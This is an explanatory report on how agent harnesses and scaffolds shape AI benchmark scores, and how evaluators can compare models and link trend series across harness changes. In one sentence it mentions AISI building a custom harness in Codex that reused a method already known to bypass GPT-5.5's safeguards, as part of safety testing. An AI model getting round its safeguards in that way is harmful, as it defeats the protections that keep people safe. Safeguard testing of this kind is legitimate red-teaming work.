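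This result may help explain why Opus 4.5 scored so much higher on CORE-Bench with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent. Claude Code had no detectable advantage over METR's simple scaffold, so CORE-Agent may have been an unusually poor fit for the model, though METR's tasks differ from CORE-Bench's. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that, after the CORE-Bench result, the HAL team began considering whether to look for scaffolds that suit specific models.

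Epoch AI's newsletter, which gives its authors' own views, recommends a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent for comparing models and leading products such as Claude Code for assessing frontier capabilities. Similarly, in its May 2026 guidance for outside evaluators, OpenAI recommends showing what a system can do with the strongest credible setup that a capable user would reasonably use. For comparing systems, it recommends keeping the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and using either one shared harness or a set of standard harnesses chosen in advance. OpenAI considers a separate harness for every system and task ideal for elicitation but impractical.

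OpenAI suggests its own Codex as a shared harness for coding agents. This could favour OpenAI's models if it has trained them to work well in Codex. Li and colleagues' results do not show a clear advantage of this kind, but GPT was the only model they ran in Codex, so their results cannot show how other developers' models would do there.

Several papers from 2026 ask for more than a single score. Zhang and colleagues want every result to come with a "harness card" that lists settings such as the tools, budgets and rules for retrying. Disclosure tells readers that two scores came from different harnesses, but not how much the harnesses contributed to the difference. The paper therefore also recommends running at least two models in each of two harnesses. It reports a larger grid, with three models and three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified:

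| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 57.2% |

A different model ranks first in each harness, though some of the leads are tiny. The variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models, partly because Zhang and colleagues chose models that were already close on a leaderboard and made one harness deliberately basic. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark cited in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses running the same model and 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness.

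Starace recommends trying at least one alternative scaffold, and Hardy and colleagues recommend several for anyone who wants to rank models independently of their scaffolds. In the earlier example of their formula, a single scaffold limited the reliability of rankings to 0.50, however many tasks the evaluator added. Two scaffolds would raise that limit to 0.67, and three to 0.75.

Testing extra scaffolds costs money, but evaluators may be able to save some by running fewer tasks. Running HAL's nine benchmarks in full cost more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues estimate that about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144.

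### Equal budgets

Giving every model and harness the same amount of one resource can leave another unequal. Vats and Golev gave each harness 15 minutes per task but did not equalise the other budget controls, because they regard those as part of the harness. An equal token limit could have constrained OpenCode but not Goose, because OpenCode used far more tokens per solved task.

An evaluator can raise a token budget to check whether it is distorting a comparison. METR first gave Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens in both scaffolds. The model's results with Claude Code had not clearly levelled off, so METR reran it in that scaffold with 32 million. The preliminary time horizon barely changed, which suggests that the original budget was not limiting the model's performance with Claude Code.

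Performance sometimes keeps rising as the token budget grows. OpenAI cites an AISI test on simulated computer networks in which increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no levelling off. OpenAI advises evaluators to describe such a score as performance at that budget, not as the model's maximum.

### Equal tuning effort

Equal effort is harder to define than an equal budget, because an engineer who has worked with a model for months will achieve more in a day than one who is new to it. A more repeatable rule would be to try the same list of harnesses on every model, allow the same number of adjustments to each harness, and choose between them using the same method and development tasks.

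Even this rule does not guarantee that every model gets equally close to its maximum. One model may work well in the first harness on the list, while another may need a harness that is not on the list. An evaluator also cannot apply a new rule to models that developers have withdrawn.

The effort spent optimising a harness also matters less if the harness was meant for a different purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised Claude Code and Codex for their own models, whereas METR had not specifically optimised ReAct or Triframe for any model family. Claude Code and Codex still did no better than ReAct and Triframe, and METR suggests this is because people mostly use the products interactively. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered to do further work, although there was no user to reply.

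### A worked example with two pairs of models

On CORE-Bench, the apparent rate of progress depends on the choice of design. The table uses the original grading and counts four months between the releases of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, and three between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5.

| Harness | Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | Points per month | Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
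| CORE-Agent for both | 33% to 44% | 2.8 | 51% to 42% | −3.0 |
| Claude Code for both | 47% to 62% | 3.8 | 42% to 78% | 12.0 |
| Better of the two for each model | 47% to 62% | 3.8 | 51% to 78% | 9.0 |
| CORE-Agent for the older, Claude Code for the newer | 33% to 62% | 7.3 | 51% to 78% | 9.0 |

For the Sonnet models, the fixed and tailored designs give fairly similar rates, 2.8 and 3.8 points per month, and the difference could easily be due to chance. An evaluator who tailored the harness only for the newer model would measure 7.3 points per month, almost twice the rate when both models have their better harness.

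Reporting scores from both a fixed harness and a tailored one shows such differences. For Sonnet 4.5, the gap between CORE-Agent and the better harness is 18 points, compared with 14 for Sonnet 4. If this gap keeps growing over several generations, the fixed harness may suit new models less well, or the tailored harnesses may be improving, but the gap alone does not show which.

Running both models in both harnesses gives more information. The model and the harness both contributed to the 29-point rise from Sonnet 4 in CORE-Agent to Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, but their shares depend on which is changed first. Changing the model first adds 11 points, and then changing the harness adds 18. Changing the harness first adds 14 points, and then changing the model adds 15.

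The same method does not work for the Opus models. Whether we change the model or the harness first, the first change lowers the score by 9 points and the second raises it by 36, for a total gain of 27. The score improves only when the new model runs in Claude Code, so we cannot tell from the data whether to credit the model or the harness.

### Which design suits which forecast

A forecaster who wants to know how quickly training is improving models should use a fixed harness, or preferably average results across several, which reduces the effect of any one harness that happens to suit some models badly. For this purpose, a model's fit with a particular harness is a source of error, although Hardy and colleagues point out that it is useful information for someone choosing a complete system.

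Better scaffolds may also count as research progress. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues recommend tracking them alongside improvements in models. An evaluator could do this by running the same model in successive scaffolds. The HAL data they analysed cover too short a period to show how quickly scaffolds are improving.

Someone forecasting when AI could help with a serious cyberattack needs scores from a harness tailored to each model, since an attacker can choose the harness. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts used Codex to build a custom harness that reused a method that had already bypassed them. But OpenAI recommends matching the test to the attacker's likely resources, because too large a budget can overstate the danger.

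For this forecast, each point on the trend should use the best harness available at the time. Running an old model in today's best harness could make the earlier system look more dangerous than it was and the trend less steep. Using the harnesses of the time counts their improvement as part of the trend, but changes in the evaluator's effort would still introduce error. Scores from a harness tailored to each model are lower bounds on the best scores the models could achieve, and their trend may be steeper or flatter than the trend in those best scores.

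**Economic use.** To forecast how much work AI will do, an evaluator should test the products that people actually use. Gundlach and colleagues also recommend holding the scaffold fixed at the one users will have if the goal is to predict performance in typical use. A test in which the AI works alone may still underestimate a product designed for people who check its work and answer its questions.

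Cost matters as well as success rate. In Li and colleagues' Terminal-Bench tests, GPT-6 Astra cost about $8 per solved task in PI and $38 in DeepSeek Harness, while Claude Opus 5 cost about $67 in PI. Gundlach and colleagues found cases in which a specialised scaffold matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the cost, a reduction they estimate usually takes about two years of algorithmic progress. The specialised scaffolds may be too closely adapted to their benchmarks to save as much on ordinary work.

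## How to link results from before and after a change of harness

To keep a single continuous series after changing harness, an evaluator has to work out how scores in the new harness relate to scores in the old one. The most direct way is to run some models in both. These anchor models serve the same purpose as the blood samples that a laboratory tests on both its old and new assays before switching.

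### Running anchor models in both harnesses

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose anchor models from several developers that cover the whole range of ability in the series.
2. Run every anchor in both harnesses on the same tasks, several times each, within the same few weeks.
3. Put the scores on a suitable scale. This usually means logarithms for time horizons and log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), for a proportion p of tasks solved.
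4. Subtract each anchor's old score from its new one. The mean difference estimates the harness offset, and the standard deviation shows how much the effect varies between models.
5. Check whether the differences grow or shrink with ability.
6. Depending on the results, convert the old scores, re-run the old models or start a new series.

The runs should be close together in time because a developer can change a closed model without changing its name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) looked for such changes by sending identical prompts on two occasions to a dated version of GPT-4.1, the only one of the original audit's four models still available under the same name. If an evaluator compares a fresh run in the new harness with a stored score from the old one, the offset will include any change in the model since the stored run.

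Repeated runs matter because a single pair of runs is weak evidence about individual tasks. *What Does a Harness Buy?* found that, on a set of hard coding tasks, swapping harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did re-running the same harness. It also cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter (the code connecting it to the benchmark) and 73.4% with a full one. An evaluator should rule out a fault like this before treating a difference between harnesses as an offset.

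Anchors work well when a change affects every model alike. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studied a platform where people compare two models' answers and can vote that both are bad. The share of "both bad" votes for 18 unchanged models rose by an average of 1.40 percentage points a month. For each model, the study then estimated the monthly shift from pairs that did not include that model. Subtracting this shift reduced the average rise to 0.19 points, so most of the drift came from the raters. An evaluator can test harness anchors similarly, by predicting each one's new score from the others.

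### How precisely a few anchors fix the offset

If the differences between the two harnesses have a standard deviation of s across n anchors, the margin of error is:

95% margin for the offset = t × s / √n

The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in s when there are few anchors. It is 2.78 for five anchors and 2.09 for twenty.

METR's five pairs of results from Vivaria and Inspect had a standard deviation of 0.27 in natural log units. The margin on the offset is therefore about 0.33, or a factor of 1.4 in either direction. If the true doubling time is 6 months and the evaluator switches harness at the midpoint of a 24-month series, an error of 0.33 (0.48 doublings) changes the fitted slope by 1.5 × 0.48 / 24 = 0.030 doublings per month. After the correction, the fitted doubling time could be from about 5.1 to 7.3 months.

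| Number of anchors | Offset known to within a factor of | Fitted doubling time (true value: 6 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.95 | 4.4 to 9.4 months |
| 5 | 1.40 | 5.1 to 7.3 months |
| 10 | 1.21 | 5.4 to 6.7 months |
| 20 | 1.13 | 5.6 to 6.4 months |

These ranges assume the same spread throughout and include no other source of error.

Adding anchors would reduce the margin more than running the same five anchors more times. If noise between runs accounts for half the variance, quadrupling the number of runs per anchor reduces the margin from 0.33 to 0.26. Even unlimited runs would leave it at 0.24, because the harness would still suit some anchors better than others.

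### Whether the difference grows with ability

To test this, the evaluator fits a line to the anchors' scores on the log scale:

new score = α + β × old score

If β is 1, the new harness shifts every model's score by about the same amount. If β is 1.2, it makes the gaps between models 20% wider, and a trend measured with it will be 20% steeper.

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) fitted this line to seven models that METR had measured both before and after its January 2026 revision, and estimated β at 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). A stretch of that size would shorten METR's old doubling time from 165 days to 137, close to the 131 that METR reported. But the revision changed the tasks as well as the software. For the five models that METR ran on the old tasks in both systems, the same calculation gives a β of 1.13 with an interval of 0.83 to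 1.43, so the software could have stretched the scale considerably or even compressed it.

Costa calculates that with seven anchors, an evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting a stretch only if it is at least about 25%. Detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 anchors with the same noise and range of ability.

Fewer anchors are needed if they span a wider range of ability. Suppose six anchors scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.35 doublings. If their time horizons are evenly spread over three doublings, roughly the range that Anthropic's retirement schedule leaves available, the margin for β is ±0.39. If they are evenly spread over six doublings, it is ±0.19. Putting three anchors at each end of the six-doubling range reduces the margin to ±0.13, but the evaluator would then miss a bend in the middle of the line.

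The result can also depend on the choice of scale. Costa found a β of 0.98 using log odds and 1.31 using plain percentages for six models tested on both MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Evaluators should therefore choose the scale before they see the anchors' scores.

### Converting, re-running or starting again

Conversion works better for a trend than for an individual model. For the 19 agents that Buchanan and colleagues ran before and after repairing Terminal-Bench 2.0, the best-fitting line was:

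new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score

An old score of 60% therefore converts to 64.5%. But Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored more than 7 points above the line. The two weakest agents scored lower on the new version, although the line predicted higher scores. Most of the repaired tasks were hard ones that weak agents rarely solve, so the repairs helped them little.

Re-running a model on the new harness gives a measured score instead of a converted one, so it is the better choice for any model that is still available. The evaluator can then convert only the scores of withdrawn models and mark them as converted on the chart. Any error in the offset affects all the converted scores equally, so averaging over many of them does not reduce that error.

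Starting a new series makes sense if few anchors are available, or if the margin for the offset is larger than the changes that forecasters want to detect. However, the new series will be shorter, so its slope will be less certain.

It helps to find out why two harnesses give different scores before choosing how to link them. With Terminal-Bench's default time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own harness. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed 32 times as long, most of the gap disappeared. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. In such cases, an evaluator could re-run the models with a longer limit instead of converting scores that mainly reflect how fast each harness works.

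### Linking through shared questions

Educational testers have long compared people who took different versions of an exam by repeating some questions across versions. If this year's candidates do better on the repeated questions than last year's did, they are probably more able. If their total scores rise by less than that improvement implies, the new questions must be harder than the ones they replaced.

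Item response theory turns this reasoning into an equation. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the two-parameter version:

probability of a correct answer = σ(a × (θ − b))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's time horizon formula, θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates people of high and low ability. A person whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. METR's formula has the same form, but METR sets each task's difficulty from the time people need to complete it, whereas item response models estimate difficulty from the answers.

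The repeated questions must stay as difficult as they were the first time. If candidates have already seen them, the candidates will look more able than they are, and the new questions will look harder than they are. The same would happen if developers trained newer models on a benchmark's public tasks.

Linking results from two harnesses requires running some of the same models on both. Shared tasks alone are not enough, because a new harness may change the difficulty of every task.

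### How the Epoch Capabilities Index sets one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one measure of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which applies the item response equation to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. The fit estimates all three at once from a table with many missing scores.

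A small example shows how overlap fills those gaps. Suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks, A and B. Model P scores 50% on A and 27% on B, so B must be one unit harder than A. Model Q has run only on B. Its score of 73% puts it one unit above B's difficulty, and therefore two units above P. The equation predicts that Q would score 88% on A.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because models that appear on many benchmarks make it possible to place those benchmarks on a common scale.

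The scores alone do not determine the zero point or the size of a unit. The predictions stay the same if we add the same number to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve every α. To fix both, Ho and colleagues gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. For a mathematics index comparable with the ECI, Epoch AI instead set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

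### When harness differences count as ability

The ECI equation has no term for the harness. Suppose Q ran on B in a harness that added half a unit, and would have scored 62% in P's harness. The fit would place Q two units above P, although the true gap is 1.5, and no one could detect the error from the scores.

This could happen because many of the scores came from outside sources that generally used different scaffolds for different models. Epoch AI ran the other benchmarks itself with consistent setups. If only one of a model's scores is too high, its other results partly correct the estimate, but they can't if newer models have better scaffolds on most benchmarks.

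Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability grew by 0.55 units a year. If better scaffolds contributed 0.1 units of that growth, the models themselves improved by 0.45 units a year. By the paper's formula for converting capability into time horizons, the horizons would then double every 5.0 months instead of every 4.1.

One solution is to treat each combination of benchmark and harness as a separate benchmark with its own difficulty and slope. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) does something similar with data from Artificial Analysis, which publishes test results. The paper assumes that a benchmark has a new version if more than half of the models' scores change between two snapshots and the median change is at least one point. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o has scores on 17 of the resulting benchmark versions between 2024 and 2026, so it helps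 link them. This method removes the average offset between harnesses if enough unchanged models have scores from before and after the change, but it does not remove differences in how well a harness suits each model.

Another solution is to estimate the scaffold's contribution separately. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, divided each agent's ability into three parts:

ability = model + scaffold + extra effect of the particular pair

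Across 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified, the model appeared to account for 53% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 38% and the particular pairing of the two for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models had run in only one scaffold, so the data could not separate the effects of most models from those of their scaffolds. In the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped properly, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has much more overlap, they were 88%, 8% and 4%.

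Bulut then predicted results for pairs of models and scaffolds that had each been run, but never together. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions were off by 7.4 points on average, no better than using the mean of the model's other runs, which was off by 7.2. On Terminal-Bench, the predictions did slightly better than that mean, with an error of 4.1 points against 4.9. Errors of this size are small enough to distinguish weak models from strong ones, but too large to reliably rank two close competitors.

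Bulut recommends running every new model in one reference scaffold, and a few strong models in every new scaffold. An evaluator who does this routinely will already have anchors when a harness has to change.

### Whether an old model can stand for new ones

Like a reference material for viral load tests, an anchor is commutable only if it responds to the change as the models of interest do. On CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 are both poor anchors for predicting Opus 4.5's score. Opus 4.1 scored 9 points lower with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent. Applying the same drop to Opus 4.5's CORE-Agent score predicts 33% with Claude Code, but it scored 78%. Sonnet 4 scored 14 points higher with Claude Code, which gives a prediction of 56%, still 22 points too low. Noise in these single runs could explain some of the error, but probably not most of it.

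Anchors of similar ability can still give the wrong offset if they all come from one developer. On the harder GAIA questions, Starace found that the scaffold with a planner, an actor and a rater beat ReAct for the three Claude models but not for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview or GPT-5.5, so an offset measured on the Claude models would have been wrong for the other two.

Bulut's results are more encouraging. The particular pairing of model and scaffold accounted for only 4% to 5% of the variance where models and scaffolds overlapped well. That share is small partly because the leaderboards include models of very different ability. On Terminal-Bench, the typical effect of a pairing was 0.31 in log odds, enough to move a model's score from 50% to about 58%. An evaluator comparing successive frontier models could easily mistake that 8-point difference for progress.

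To test commutability, an evaluator can run new models in both harnesses for a while after the switch. The new models take the place of patient samples. The evaluator works out how their scores in the two harnesses relate, then checks whether the older anchors fit that relationship.

The test needs more models than most evaluators have. With a spread like that of METR's five pairs, another model's time horizon could change by any factor from 0.41 to 2.12 and still fit the pattern. If new models cannot run in the old harness, the evaluator cannot do the test and has to assume that the anchors are commutable. Perrier (2025) notes in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that AI evaluation has little metrology, the science of measurement, where such tests are routine.

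### What to publish when a harness changes

Every change that can move scores needs a new version number. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Artificial Analysis has rescaled its index at least five times under the same name. After each change, the median ratio of a model's new score to its old one was between 0.56 and 0.88. Someone who combined saved copies of the index could conclude that an unchanged model had become up to 44% worse. Buchanan and colleagues recommend numbered releases with a fingerprint of each task's files and a public record of changes.

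A chart should show the switch as a break in the line, with the anchors plotted on both sides and the offset given with its margin of error. In January 2026, METR plotted its old estimates in grey and its new ones in blue, and used both colours for the three early results it had carried over. It also published the data for both versions, so other people could fit their own trends.

Costa recommends that every forecast state the exact model, scaffold, tools, grader and budget, along with the method used to link benchmark versions. If the grader is an AI model, the forecast should also state its version. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested AI models that grade essays and found that updates changed how severely they graded, in no consistent direction.

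### What to save before a model disappears

When a model is no longer available, evaluators can sometimes use its archived transcripts instead of rerunning it. If only the grader changes, they can score the old attempts again, as long as the archive includes the files the agent produced. If some tasks turn out to be faulty, they can drop those tasks and recalculate the old scores. Transcripts do not help when the scaffold changes, because the model might have acted differently with the new one.

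*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing results question by question. Its archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. Each record keeps the original question separate from the text the model received, so a later reader can see what the harness added. But developers can more easily train on tasks that have been published, so evaluators may prefer to keep some of the archive private.

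Archived results need to be checked for errors. Bulut found a SWE-bench run with a reported score of 69.6%, but its task file marked every task as unsolved. Including this run and another faulty one would have made the estimated variance of the pair effect on SWE-bench more than five times as large.

When a developer announces a model's retirement date, the evaluator should rerun the model in the old harness and run it in any new one that is ready. The weakest and strongest models should take priority because their results do the most to determine β. Open-weight models can serve as anchors for much longer, and Costa recommends testing a fixed group of them repeatedly. However, none of the 35 open-weight models in Costa's incomplete sample had a METR time horizon, and open-weight anchors might respond to a new harness differently from closed models.

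### A shared format for results

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common format and a public database for evaluation results. Each record describes who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, and what the score means. It can also include the model's answers and an agent's tool calls. Software converts results from Inspect and two other popular evaluation programs into this format.

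The database keeps conflicting results. For example, published MMLU scores for Meta's LLaMA 65B include 63.7 and 48.8, which differ because they came from different harnesses. Contributors cannot overwrite an accepted record, so a correction does not erase the earlier result.

The format helped Batzner and colleagues find out why some results did not repeat. They re-ran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared the answers with the official records. On one benchmark, the same test recipe had selected different questions because the order of the data had changed. On another, the official record contained only empty answers from one model, all marked wrong.

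By May 2026 the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* estimates that repeating the collected evaluations could cost up to $370,000, excluding those that use agents or reasoning models. But most records lack details needed to link two harnesses. Averaged across the 31 source formats, only 23% of records include the temperature and 27% include the service that ran the model. The format can flag a missing setting, but nobody can recover it if the original evaluator did not save it.
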